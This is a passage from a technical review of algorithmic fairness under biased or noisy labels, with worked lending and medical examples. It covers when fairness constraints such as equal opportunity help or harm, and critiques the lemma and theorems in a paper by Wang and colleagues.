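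But applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the true label, which the records rarely show. The example assumes that the two areas have equally many offenders. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people arrested elsewhere, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers suggest collecting true labels for a sample that might be too small to train a model on but large enough to show which inputs to keep.

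They tested the idea against a measure of actual need, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another to predict it from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. A hospital with good health data would presumably do better to predict health directly, but one with only cost data could still benefit from leaving out these inputs.

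### Scoring applicants on a rubric

Deciding which inputs to drop is harder when they are 1,000 numbers from a text embedding, none of which has an obvious meaning. Isley and colleagues' embedding-based models learned to favour men from deliberately biased admissions scores. As an alternative, they worked with the master's programme's admissions staff to draw up a rubric of 396 measures that ought to count: 14 for essays, 8 for work history, 39 for reference letters and 335 for academic record, such as grades in particular courses. A language model rated every application on each measure, and a simple linear model learned to predict the biased admissions scores from those ratings.

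They considered three alternatives that keep the embeddings:

- Orthogonalisation removes all information about gender from the embeddings. Isley and colleagues rejected it without testing it, because it forces the programme to admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants, which is unfair to whichever group is better qualified.
- Redaction removes explicit signs of gender, as in the earlier experiment.
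- Marginalisation scores a male and a female version of each application and averages the two.

Like redaction, marginalisation guarantees that a model will pass the swap test. In the embedding-based model, however, it unexpectedly penalises qualified women, because it removes the model's slight baseline preference for women without supplying the information that the embeddings missed.

The rubric-based model showed almost no bias in the swap test. At every level of added bias, it admitted the most gender-balanced classes of any model tested, and the ones with the highest original scores. The share of women it admitted stayed roughly stable as the labels got worse, whereas the embedding-based model ended up admitting almost none. Marginalisation did better than redaction, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the rubric-based model.

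Judging from the earlier weighted average, this is probably because label errors barely change the ranking when the inputs contain little information about gender. Isley and colleagues also tested a model that used both the rubric and the embeddings. It predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone but the original scores worse, as expected from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem. A developer who compared the models on the observed labels would therefore choose the one that predicts the original scores less accurately.

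This is strong evidence that the choice of inputs matters, but the test favours the rubric. It treats admissions officers' scores as the truth, and staff from the same programme helped to write the rubric, so the two are likely to agree. The experiment could not detect any bias in the officers' original scores, and the bias it added depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can still distort how much weight each criterion gets. If women do more public service, for example, a model trained on scores biased against women may learn to undervalue public service. Isley and colleagues also acknowledge that a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and that leaving out group membership can be a mistake in medicine, where it sometimes helps to predict risk, or when a university wants to practise affirmative action.

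### Modelling how the label arose

Dropping a feature discards any information it carries about the true label. Mikhaeil and colleagues prefer to keep the feature and model explicitly how it affects the observed label. Their hierarchical Bayesian model treats the true label as unknown. One part describes how people's features relate to the true label, and another describes how the true label gives rise to the observed one. The developer supplies a prior, meaning a range of plausible values, for each number in the model, and the data narrow those ranges where possible.

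In Mikhaeil and colleagues' simulation of policing, the data cannot separate the effect of neighbourhood on crime from its effect on arrests, so the developer has to supply good priors for some of the parameters. With priors centred on the true values, the model predicted crime almost as well as one trained on true labels, and better than ordinary models, whether or not those used neighbourhood as an input. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, but they became related again when the researchers gave the model the wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and crime. They say any prediction of crime from arrests will depend on prior assumptions about crime.

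Their second example, diabetes, is more promising because outside evidence exists. They used a national health survey in which people report whether they have a diagnosis and also have their blood sugar measured, which reveals undiagnosed cases. They model each person as having an unobserved severity, and assume that a doctor diagnoses diabetes only when severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. They also assume that nobody gets a false diagnosis.

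Raising the threshold multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by roughly the same factor for everyone with the same insurance status. If that factor were 0.7, people with a 5% risk of diabetes would have a 3.6% chance of a diagnosis, so doctors would miss 29% of cases among them. Doctors would miss 18% of cases among people with a 50% risk. This is feature-dependent noise, and the model can handle it because the developer has specified its form.

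The diagnosis data cannot determine the thresholds, so Mikhaeil and colleagues based them on the published figures of 29% and 16%. The resulting predictions closely matched those of a model trained on blood sugar results, for both insured and uninsured people. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status made them worse. The method first requires a survey with blood tests, but one national survey could serve many hospitals that have only diagnoses. It also has to score people using the characteristic that affects the record, which the law may forbid if that characteristic is race or sex.

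### Decisions that change the outcome

The decision may also affect both the true label and the observed one. Guerdan and colleagues point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise her costs and improve her health. Past records then reflect earlier decisions as well as patients' needs.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the data on health costs with this in mind. They measured how often high cost wrongly indicated high need, and how often low cost hid it:

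| Patients | Upward flip rate | Downward flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% |
| Not enrolled in the programme | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

Enrolled patients probably get closer supervision, which costs money whether or not they are very sick, so a single pair of flip rates for all patients would be badly wrong for those enrolled.

Their method predicts the true label separately for each possible decision, such as enrolling a patient or not. To predict what would happen without enrolment, it trains on the patients who did not enrol and gives more weight to those who resemble enrolled patients, so that the sample represents all patients. It then applies the surrogate loss described earlier, with flip rates specific to that decision. The method works only if the data include everything that influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, and if every kind of patient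 had some chance of receiving each decision.

The method also needs the flip rates. If these are constant, the score is a straight-line function of the true probability, so knowing the true probability at two points is enough to find both rates. A developer might assume that the person with the lowest score has no chance of being positive and that the person with the highest is certain to be. In group B of the running example, the lowest score is 3.5% and the highest is 66.5%, so these assumptions would give an upward flip rate of 3.5% and a downward one of 33.5%. The real rates are zero and 30%, so these estimates are much closer than confident learning's 15% and 39%. A developer could also use a base rate from an outside study as one of the two points.

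In a simulation with 60,000 people, Guerdan and colleagues varied the flip rates and measured how accurately each model predicted what would happen without intervention:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores label errors and the effect of the decision | 47–56% |
| Uses true labels but ignores the effect of the decision | 60–62% |
| Allows for the decision but ignores label errors | 51–75% |
| Corrects for both, with estimated flip rates | 65–69% |
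| Corrects for both, with known flip rates | 73–75% |
| Uses true labels and allows for the decision | 77% |

According to the second row, the model would have been wrong about nearly two people in five even with perfect labels. Allowing for the decision but ignoring label errors worked best, at 75%, when the errors were equally common in both directions, and worst when they were all in one direction.

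The estimated flip rates were less reliable on real data. The researchers added label errors to data from Oregon's health insurance lottery, in which nobody's estimated risk of a new chronic condition exceeded about 85%. The assumption that somebody was certain to become ill was therefore false, and the method performed poorly when it relied on it. The method did well when it used the true base rate and assumed that somebody had no risk, but outside an experiment the base rate would have to come from a separate study.

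### More data from the same source

Developers often respond to a model's poor performance on a minority group by collecting more data about that group. This reduces random error, but if the new labels come from the same biased source, it can also make the model reproduce the bias more closely. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) showed experimentally that collecting more data can make bias worse when the labels are biased. It also found that fairness constraints imposed during collection may not solve the problem if they rely on the observed labels.

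This can happen when a model has few examples of a group, because many models then fall back on the general pattern. Suppose a model scores group B as if each of B's bands contained an extra 100 correctly labelled records from group A. B's own records have e+ = 0.3 as usual, and the cut-off is 0.5.

| Records from B | B's score | B's approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95p | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.85p | 40% |
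| 10,000 | 0.73p | 30% |

With 200 records from B, the model mostly applies what it learned from A and makes the right decisions for B, but with 10,000 it has learned B's records well enough to reproduce their errors. A developer who tested the model on more of B's files would think the extra data had helped, because the model would predict the labels in those files more accurately. If the two groups' inputs really did predict repayment in different ways, the small sample would cause errors of its own. But a budget for 9,000 more files might be better spent on checking a few hundred of the existing ones.

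### Labels missing for people the lender refused

Lenders usually learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an auditor who has labels only for approved people measures a recall of 100% in every group, because every good borrower in her data got a loan. The measured gap in recall is therefore always zero, however unfairly the lender behaves. In the first confusion matrix, for example, her data would leave out the 150 good borrowers whom the lender refused.

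The lender can fill in the missing labels with a model's predictions, but errors in those predictions then distort the comparison. If a lender refuses 70% of a group and underestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by an average of 10 percentage points, it will underestimate the whole group's repayment rate by 7 percentage points. The model is also most likely to be wrong about people unlike anyone the lender has approved.

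Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender approve some applicants it is unsure about. Their algorithm makes lending decisions partly at random and trains a model on the people approved so far, giving more weight to those who resemble the people refused. It penalises a lending rule if the estimated gap between groups is too large or if the refused applicants differ too much from past borrowers for the estimates to be reliable.

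They tested it in a simulation where borrowers have credit scores from 1 to 10, which rise by one after a repayment and fall by one after a default. The lender started with 1,000 units of money:

| Method | Gap in recall | Lender's funds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three methods with fairness constraints, using labels of approved people | 30–41 points | 1,627–1,630 |
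| Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm | 3 points | 1,246 |
| Fairness constraint, using everyone's true label | 5 points | 1,157 |

The three existing methods behaved much like the profit-maximiser because the gap they were designed to reduce always appeared to be zero. The new algorithm nearly eliminated the real gap, but the lender gained only 246 units instead of 625. In a version that always refused the least promising applicants, the gap was 5 points and the funds reached 1,326. The new algorithm did less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to make the groups equally likely to pass an exam. The gap was 12 points, compared with 15 for the profit-maximiser, and no method reached the target of 5.

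Approving uncertain applicants can also hurt them. In the lending simulation, a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score than if the lender had refused her. A court that released defendants at random to learn about them would risk other people's safety. The algorithm also assumes that the labels of approved people are correct. If the files still list 30% of group B's good borrowers as defaulters, each extra loan to B adds another record from the same biased source.

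## Does a fairness constraint on noisy labels help or harm?

Blum and Stangl prove that an equal opportunity constraint can help a lender with biased records make the right decisions. Wang and colleagues prove that a constraint of this kind can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair. Later work, such as *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, repeats this warning without qualification.

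The relevant difference between the two papers is the direction of the label errors. Blum and Stangl allow only downward flips, while both of Wang and colleagues' worked examples and their main theorem on harm include upward flips. Wang and colleagues instead explain the difference by saying that the earlier result assumes the same noise in every group, but in Blum and Stangl's model all the wrong labels belong to group B.

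### Two small examples

In the first example, group A has 100 people, all correctly labeled, and group B has 400 people. Half of each group is truly positive, and one yes-or-no feature identifies exactly which half. B's records list 70% of its true negatives as positive. According to Wang and colleagues, the best rule with equal measured recall then approves people based on a second feature that is unrelated to the label. Recall is 50% in both groups, and accuracy in A falls from 100% to 50%.

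Approving everyone is a better rule than the one in the paper. It also gives equal measured recall, and it disagrees with only 110 of the recorded labels, compared with 250 for the paper's rule. A lender using a single rule for both groups would approve everyone even without the constraint, because recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives at every combination of features. A lender using separate rules would approve the good applicants in A and everyone in B, which also satisfies the constraint. The constraint therefore doesn't change either lender's decisions. Group A is harmed only when the lender cannot tell the groups apart, and that harm occurs with or without the constraint.

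The constraint does harm in the second example. Group A has 400 people, all with correct labels, and group B has 600, with a quarter of the labels wrong in each direction. The lender must use a single rule for both groups. Without a constraint, the rule that best fits the records makes 100 mistakes, all in B. When measured recall must be equal in both groups, the best rule makes 300 mistakes, 200 in A and 100 in B. Its measured recall is 50% in both groups, but its true recall is 50% in A and 67% in B. If the labels had been correct, the constraint would not have added any mistakes, because a rule with 100% recall in both groups would have made only 100.

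### The dividing line

An equal opportunity constraint can equalise only measured recall, the share of recorded positives whom the lender approves. Measured recall stays accurate if positives are mislabelled as negatives at a constant rate. But if negatives are mislabelled as positives, a good classifier will refuse most of them, so its measured recall will be lower than its true recall.

Suppose that A's labels in the running example are correct and B's have e- = 0.3. B's labels mark 650 people as positive, but 150 of them are really negative. The correct decisions approve 375 of the 500 true positives and 37.5 of the 150 mislabeled negatives, so measured recall is 412.5/650, or 63.5%, in B and 75% in A. The constraint therefore rules out the correct decisions, even though true recall is 75% in both groups.

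A constraint that rules out the correct decisions isn't always harmful, because a lender with bad records might not have made them anyway. The table compares the lender's decisions with and without the constraint when each group has 1,000 people. The lender may approve part of a band at random if that is the cheapest way to satisfy the constraint.

| B's flip rates | Rule | Approval rate: A / B | True recall: A / B | True errors |
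|---|---|---|---|---|
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0 | No constraint | 50% / 30% | 75% / 51% | 540 |
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0 | Equal opportunity | 40% / 40% | 64% / 64% | 520 |
| e+ = 0, e- = 0.3 | No constraint | 50% / 70% | 75% / 91% | 540 |
| e+ = 0, e- = 0.3 | Equal opportunity | 50% / 62% | 75% / 86% | 517 |
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0.3 | No constraint | 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% | 500 |
| e+ = 0.3, e- = 0.3 | Equal opportunity | 45% / 60% | 70% / 84% | 515 |

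With upward flips alone, the constraint helps even though it equalises recall on the recorded labels rather than true recall. Without the constraint, the lender approves too many people in B, and with it, the lender refuses some of them. Recorded recall is then 75% in both groups, while true recall differs by 11 percentage points.

The constraint does the clearest harm when the flip rates are equal. At a cut-off of 0.5, these label errors change no decisions, so the lender's decisions were already right for both groups. But B's measured recall is only 60%, which suggests a gap that doesn't exist. To satisfy the constraint, the lender approves more people in B and fewer in A until measured recall is about 70% in both groups, which creates a true gap of 14 points.

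The result also depends on group size. If B has only upward flips and is three times as large as A, changing decisions about B would add too many recorded errors, so the lender changes its decisions about A instead. It approves 70 of the 100 people in A's band at 0.45 and makes seven more mistakes, while decisions about B do not improve. Wang and colleagues warn about this harm to the group with clean labels, though it is small here.

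A group with clean labels can also do worse under downward flips. In the first two rows of the table, recall in A falls from 75% to 64% because of errors in B's files. The total number of mistakes falls, but fewer good borrowers in A get loans.

### A faulty lemma

Wang and colleagues base their theorems on the doubtful formula for true recall described earlier, their Lemma 1:

recall = (1 − e+) × measured recall + e+ × measured FPR

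The formula assumes that decisions are unrelated to the true label among people with the same *recorded* label. This conflicts with the paper's own noise model, in which decisions are unrelated to the recorded label among people with the same *true* label. Both conditions can hold only in special cases, such as when the labels have no errors or the classifier is no better than chance.

The lemma can understate recall even for a perfect classifier. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 is truly positive, e+ is 0.3 and e- is zero. The files list 350 people as positive, and the classifier approves all of them, so measured recall is 100%. It also approves the 150 good borrowers among the 650 people recorded as negative, so measured FPR is 23%. The lemma gives a recall of 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 23%, or 77%, but true recall is 100%.

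The lemma reverses which label flips distort measured recall. It implies that measured recall equals true recall when e+ is zero, however many labels flip upward, and that measured recall is wrong when labels flip only downward. A developer who relied on it would distrust equal opportunity when labels flip only downward, although the constraint works then, and would trust it when labels flip only upward, although it fails.

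### What survives of the theorems

#### Theorem 1: the useless classifier

The first theorem concerns two identical groups, one with correct labels and the other with labels flipped at equal rates in both directions. If measured recall is equal across the two groups, the classifier's recall must equal its FPR, which makes it useless.

The proof relies on the lemma, but the conclusion still holds if the lender uses the same rule for both groups. True recall and FPR are then the same in A and B. Measured recall is accurate in A, but in B it is (1 − a) × recall + a × FPR, where a is the share of B's recorded positives who are truly negative. The two measured recalls can be equal only if a is zero or recall equals FPR. To make them equal in the running example with both flip rates at 0.3, the lender would have to approve everyone, refuse everyone or choose at random, and it would be wrong about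 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants instead of 500.

Allowing a small gap doesn't help much. The measured gap is a × (recall − FPR), and a is 30% here, so a tolerance of two percentage points would let recall exceed FPR by only about seven points. Letting the lender use separate rules for the groups helps far more. With that change and everything else the same, the constraint adds only 15 mistakes (bottom row of the table).

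The corrected proof also removes the conflict with the recovery theorem. The original proof uses only e+, so it implies the same collapse when all the errors are downward. But a is zero in that case, and a shared rule that is right for both groups satisfies the constraint.

Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, describes a similar collapse when the noise is in the evidence about each person instead of the training labels. He compares a signal that is equally unreliable for everyone with one that is perfect for one group and twice as unreliable for the other. The average error is the same, and without a fairness constraint both signals are equally useful for the decision he considers. Equalized odds, however, permits only rules that ignore the second signal. Suppose that signal is never wrong about group A and is wrong about 20% of group B. Any rule that acts on it will have higher recall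 in group A, and a lender who sees only the signal can't compensate. So a constraint can make a classifier useless even when every label is correct, if the evidence is better for one group and the rule can't take group into account.

#### Theorem 2: equal flip rates

Wang and colleagues also claim that when the flip rates are the same in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels satisfies it on the true labels. This is correct if the groups have the same base rate. Otherwise it can fail, because measured error rates also depend on the base rate, as shown earlier.

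Suppose that 600 people in one group of 1,000 would repay and 400 in another, and that e+ = 0.2 in both groups, with no defaulters recorded as having repaid. A classifier has a measured recall of 75% and a measured FPR of 20% in each group. The first group has 520 recorded negatives, and the classifier approves 104 of them. But 120 of the 520 would in fact repay, and the classifier approves 90 of those, so it approves only 14 of the 400 people who would default. The same calculation for the second group gives 76 out of 600. The true FPRs are therefore 3.5% and 12.7%, although the measured FPRs are equal.

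Equal opportunity has the same weakness when the errors are upward. Suppose both groups instead have e- = 0.2 and no downward flips. A classifier with a true recall of 75% and a true FPR of 12.5% in each group will have a measured recall of 68% in the first and 61% in the second. The constraint would push the lender to correct this difference, which comes entirely from the groups' different base rates, so the constraint is not guaranteed to be safe even when label error rates are the same in both groups.

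#### Theorem 3: unfairness that the records hide

According to the third theorem, if a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the records but flip rates differ between groups, then

gap in true recall = (measured recall − measured FPR) × difference in e+

and the gap in true FPR is the same expression with e- in place of e+.

Suppose half of each group is truly positive, A's labels are correct, and B's have e+ = 0.3. A classifier has a measured recall of 75% and a measured FPR of 25% in both groups. The theorem predicts a 15-point gap in true recall and no gap in true FPR. But true recall is 75% in both groups, while true FPR is 25% in A and 10% in B. The formula happens to give the right size for the gap in this example but assigns it to the wrong rate. The general warning is still sound: a classifier that passes an equalized odds test on noisy labels will often fail it on true ones.

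### The income experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the first theorem on Adult, the standard dataset about income. They flipped 30% of women's labels in each direction and left men's labels alone. They then trained one classifier without a constraint and another with equal measured recall:

| | Women: no constraint / constraint | Men: no constraint / constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.1% / 96.4% | 92.4% / 98.3% |
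| False positive rate | 53.4% / 78.1% | 46.8% / 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% / 88.3% | 80.4% / 73.0% |

The constrained classifier marks most people positive whatever their true label, and men lose more accuracy than women even though the men's labels were correct. The figures imply that about 89% of women and 69% of men are truly positive, so "positive" must mean the lower income class. Marking every woman positive would therefore have been slightly more accurate for women than using the constrained classifier.

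This looks like the collapse in the theorem, but the groups are far from identical, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The constraint also partly worked, narrowing the gap in recall from 4.7 points to 1.8. Recall must have been measured against the true labels, because no ordinary classifier could agree with 92% of women's labels after 30% of them had been flipped at random.

The identities don't explain why the false positive rates rose so much. Few women are truly negative, so only about 5% of women's recorded positives are wrong. That puts the unconstrained classifier's measured recall for women at about 94.9%, only 2.5 points above men's, so a small adjustment should have closed the gap. Instead, measured recall under the constraint works out to about 95.5% for women and 98.3% for men, a gap of similar size in the other direction. The training method may have overshot. Wang and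 colleagues don't report what the same constraint did with correct labels, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the noise.

Their milder test on the same data, mentioned earlier, does include that comparison. With an equalized odds constraint and the same errors in women's labels, the largest true gap in recall or FPR was 7.2 points, compared with 0.5 when the labels were correct, and accuracy was 81.4% instead of 83.8%. This is better evidence that wrong labels can keep a constraint from working, and it suggests a smaller loss of accuracy than the first experiment. It doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, because the constraint was equalized odds and the errors ran in both directions.

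### Which requirements withstand which errors

Liao and Naghizadeh ask when a lender that satisfies a fairness requirement on biased data also satisfies it on unbiased data. They assume that each applicant has a single score, that the chance of repaying always rises with the score, and that the lender chooses a cut-off for each group. They reach the same dividing line without using Wang and colleagues' lemma.

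When the records list some of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers as bad, demographic parity and equal opportunity continue to hold, while equality of false positive rates fails. When the records list some of the advantaged group's bad borrowers as good, demographic parity and equal false positive rates hold, and equal opportunity fails. (Their proposition on these upward errors also states that the lender's cut-offs rise, which looks like a slip, since the errors make applicants seem better than they are.)

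A classifier can satisfy a fairness requirement and still make wrong decisions. When some positive labels in one group are wrongly recorded as negative, the cut-offs rise for both groups under any of the three requirements, and the lender's profit falls under demographic parity or equal opportunity. Liao and Naghizadeh see a benefit in this, because it gives the lender more reason to correct the errors. A lender loses little by neglecting a small group's records when it has no constraint, but under a constraint those errors also make it turn away good customers in the larger group.

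They also find that demographic parity is more sensitive than equal opportunity to downward flips if the affected group's base rate is low enough. Their formulas suggest this is because a group's influence on the shared standard depends on its size under demographic parity, but on its number of members who would repay under equal opportunity. In the credit score data, Black borrowers were 12% of the population but only about 6% of those who would repay, so errors in their labels had less influence under equal opportunity.

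#### Tests on real data

In those credit data, the gap in false positive rates grew from under one percentage point to about four as Liao and Naghizadeh added downward flips, while demographic parity and equal opportunity continued to hold. The lender excluded Black borrowers completely when it had no constraint, and every constraint prevented this. When the bias was severe, a lender required to equalise false positive rates made more money than one that tried only to maximise profit, although its false positive rates were no longer equal by then.

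They ran further tests on the income data and on German credit records, where the groups were people under and over 30. This time a positive label meant a high income or a good credit risk. They gradually flipped more labels and measured how quickly each requirement broke down. The figures below are the percentage points of true violation added, on average, by each 10-point rise in the flip rate:

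| Requirement imposed | Income: women's positives flipped | Income: men's negatives flipped | Credit: younger people's positives flipped | Credit: older people's negatives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.19 | 5.44 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| Equalized odds | 0.56 | 5.75 | 1.31 | 1.66 |

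The income results fit the theory well. Equal opportunity was barely affected when women's high incomes were mislabelled, but it broke down quickly when men's low incomes were mislabelled. The exception is equal opportunity in the last column, which should have failed under the theory but didn't. Liao and Naghizadeh note that older people with bad credit made up only 15% of the dataset, compared with 44% for older people with good credit. Even a high upward flip rate therefore adds few wrong labels to the recorded positives. Recall was also already high in both groups, so a gap had little room to grow.

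As in the running example, constrained classifiers were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones when measured against the correct labels. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the constraint keeps a model from fitting the biased labels too closely.

#### Errors in the inputs

The pattern changes if the labels are right but the inputs are wrong. Suppose the training data understate credit scores in group B, and the lender later applies its rule to accurate scores. Demographic parity can fail because the lender chose B's cut-off to approve a certain share of the understated scores. Equal opportunity still holds if the training scores of truly positive people are accurate, and false positive rates stay equal if those of truly negative people are. When Liao and Naghizadeh lowered only the scores of B's good borrowers in a simulation, false positive rates stayed equal, but demographic parity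 and equal opportunity failed.

#### Errors in the labels

The table below shows whether meeting a requirement on the recorded labels guarantees meeting it on the true ones. It assumes that flip rates are constant within each group. If they vary, only the demographic parity column is reliable. In the example of the careful and careless firms, even purely downward errors distorted measured recall.

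Demographic parity passes in every case because it does not depend on labels. The equal calibration column follows from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, under which only differences in flip rates matter.

| Label errors | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Equal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward only, at different rates in different groups | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
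| Upward only, at different rates in different groups | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both directions, at different rates in different groups | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Both directions, with the same flip rates but different base rates | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both directions, with the same flip rates and the same base rates | No, unless false positive rates are also equal | No, unless recall is also equal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

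## Can label errors be told apart from a real difference between groups?

Suppose a lender's files show 50% of group A repaying and 35% of group B. The files may wrongly record many group B borrowers as not having repaid, or group B may really repay less often. The lender should make different decisions in the two cases, but it can't tell from the files alone which is true.

### Two worlds with the same records

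In the first scenario, the running example, half of group B would repay, but the files list 30% of these borrowers as defaulters. In the second, only 35% of group B would repay, and every label is correct.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B who would repay | 50% | 35% |
| Good borrowers listed as defaulters | 30% | None |
| Share of B listed as repaying | 35% | 35% |
| Scores, from the lowest band to the highest | 3.5% to 66.5% | 3.5% to 66.5% |
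| Bands to approve at a cut-off of 0.5 | Top five | Top three |

The correct decision for the bands that score 0.385 and 0.455 differs between the two worlds. In the first, 120 of these 200 people would repay, so refusing them all leads to 40 more mistakes than approving them all. In the second, only 84 would repay, so approving them all leads to 32 more mistakes than refusing them all.

Collecting more files of the same kind would let the lender measure the same scores more precisely, but it wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart. People in a given band have the same chance of a "repaid" label in both worlds, so any set of files the lender could collect is equally likely in both.

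The files are also consistent with many other error rates and base rates. If the errors are all downward and occur at a constant rate, e+ could be anything from zero to 33.5%, which puts B's base rate between 35% and about 53%. A higher e+ would require more than 100% of the top band to repay. If the error rate can vary from band to band, the base rate could be anything from 35% to 100%.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a similar example for one person. If she has a 70% chance of being labeled positive, she could be certain to be truly positive, with both flip rates at 30%, or she could have a 70% chance of being truly positive, with a flip rate of 10% for positives (e+) and about 23% for negatives (e-).

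In medicine, it is hard to tell a rare condition from an underreported one. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors diagnose only about 25% of cases of intimate partner violence, and that this share differs between racial groups. Two groups could therefore have similar numbers of diagnoses even if one suffers much more violence.

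### Assumptions that break the tie

The lender can choose between the worlds by making a further assumption. But any estimate it calculates from the same files will be the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. A method needs information that isn't in the files to be right in both.

| Basis for the estimate | Estimated e+, first world (really 30%) | Estimated e+, second world (really zero) |
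|---|---|---|
| A and B have equal base rates | 30% | 30% |
| Matching bands in A and B have the same risk | 30% | 30% |
| Somebody in B is certain to repay | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Confident learning | 39% | 39% |
| Three independent labels for each person | 30% | Zero |
| Checking a random sample of files | About 30% | Zero |

#### Equal base rates

If B repays as often as A and the errors are all downward, e+ must be 1 − 35/50, or 30%. Whether equal base rates are plausible depends on the subject. They are a fair guess for drug crimes, where surveys suggest that white people offend at least as often as Black people. They are a weaker guess for violent crimes, where limited evidence cited by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests.

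The guess about drug crimes is based on surveys, not arrest records. Even if two groups offend at the same rate in the general population, their members who end up in court may reoffend at different rates.

#### Equal risk for people with the same features

Shanmugam and Pierson make a weaker assumption. They let groups have different base rates, but assume that people with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group. They also assume there are no false diagnoses and doctors miss a constant share of cases within each group. A person's chance of being diagnosed is then their risk multiplied by the share of true cases that doctors diagnose in their group.

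In the running example, each band in B has 0.7 times the score of the matching band in A. On this assumption, B's good borrowers are 70% as likely as A's to have correct records. The method gives the ratio of the two groups' base rates, which is 1 here, but not the base rates themselves.

Shanmugam and Pierson simulated illnesses using real hospital records. Some older methods produced ratios more than four times too high, while their own method stayed accurate. The simulated illnesses satisfied the equal-risk assumption, so the results are not evidence that real illnesses do.

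They offer two checks on the assumptions. The model should predict diagnoses about as well as one that can treat the groups differently, and its predictions should match the recorded diagnosis rates in each group. They acknowledge that these checks can refute the assumptions but not prove them, and in the lending example both worlds pass.

They also argue that the method is still useful if the group with more cases also has a higher risk given the same symptoms, because it then correctly identifies the worse-affected group and gives a lower bound on the disparity. In the second world, the true ratio of A's base rate to B's is 1.43 and the estimate is 1. The lower bound holds, but an estimate of 1 means no disparity, so the method fails to identify the group with the higher rate.

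#### Anchor points

An anchor point is a person whose features make their true label certain. The earlier shortcut treats B's highest scorer as an anchor point by assuming she is certain to repay. Her score is 0.665, so the shortcut estimates e+ as 1 − 0.665, or 33.5%.

In the first world, this is slightly too high because even the best borrowers have a 95% chance of repaying, but it's close enough to give the right decisions. In the second world, the best borrowers have a 66.5% chance of repaying, and the method wrongly counts all of their real defaults as label errors.

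Shanmugam and Pierson consider anchor points unrealistic in medicine, because a set of symptoms rarely makes a diagnosis certain.

#### What selective classification guarantees

The usual anchor method relies on a single score, so one bad estimate can ruin it. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use a larger set of people. They train a rule to accept as few recorded negatives as possible while still accepting at least a certain share of people. They then apply the rule to fresh records and estimate e+ as the share of accepted people whom those records list as negative.

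With two possible labels, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

2(R + ε) / (1 − e+ − e-) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

Here R is the share of true negatives that even the best possible rule would accept, ε is how far the trained rule falls short of the best one on the recorded labels, and m is the number of people accepted.

Suppose the rule accepts exactly B's top band in the first world. R is 5% and ε is zero, so the first term is 14 percentage points. At 95% confidence, the second term is 27 points if the rule accepts 100 people and 2.7 points if it accepts 10,000. The guarantee is cautious, since the estimate is off by only 3.5 points on average, but more data cannot bring the guaranteed bound below 14 points.

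In the second world, R is 33.5% and the first term is 67 points. The guarantee is correct in both worlds, but a lender can't calculate it without knowing R, and R depends on which world the lender is in.

The method also requires the flip rates e+ and e- to add up to less than 1 and to depend only on the true label, so a lender would have to apply it to each group separately. De Juan and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when one class is rare.

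The main advantage of de Juan and colleagues' method is that it needs less data. Halving its sampling error takes four times as much data. With ten features, halving the error of a method that relies on a single score could take about 4,000 times as much, by a worst-case formula they cite. In tests on letters and handwritten digits, their method's error kept falling as they added data, while the anchor method's error levelled off.

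They also suggest plotting the share of accepted people who have a positive label as the rule accepts more people. In their experiments, this share typically plateaued near the true rate, then fell sharply as the rule began to accept other classes. In group B, the share would stay at 66.5% across the top band in both worlds. A plateau therefore shows that the top-ranked people are alike, but not that they are certain to be positive.

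#### Noise that ignores features

Both worlds have constant flip rates within each group, so assuming constant rates doesn't help the lender tell the worlds apart. But the methods above rely on this assumption to turn scores into flip rates. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that the assumption is often false, because difficult, ambiguous or degraded examples are more likely to be mislabeled.

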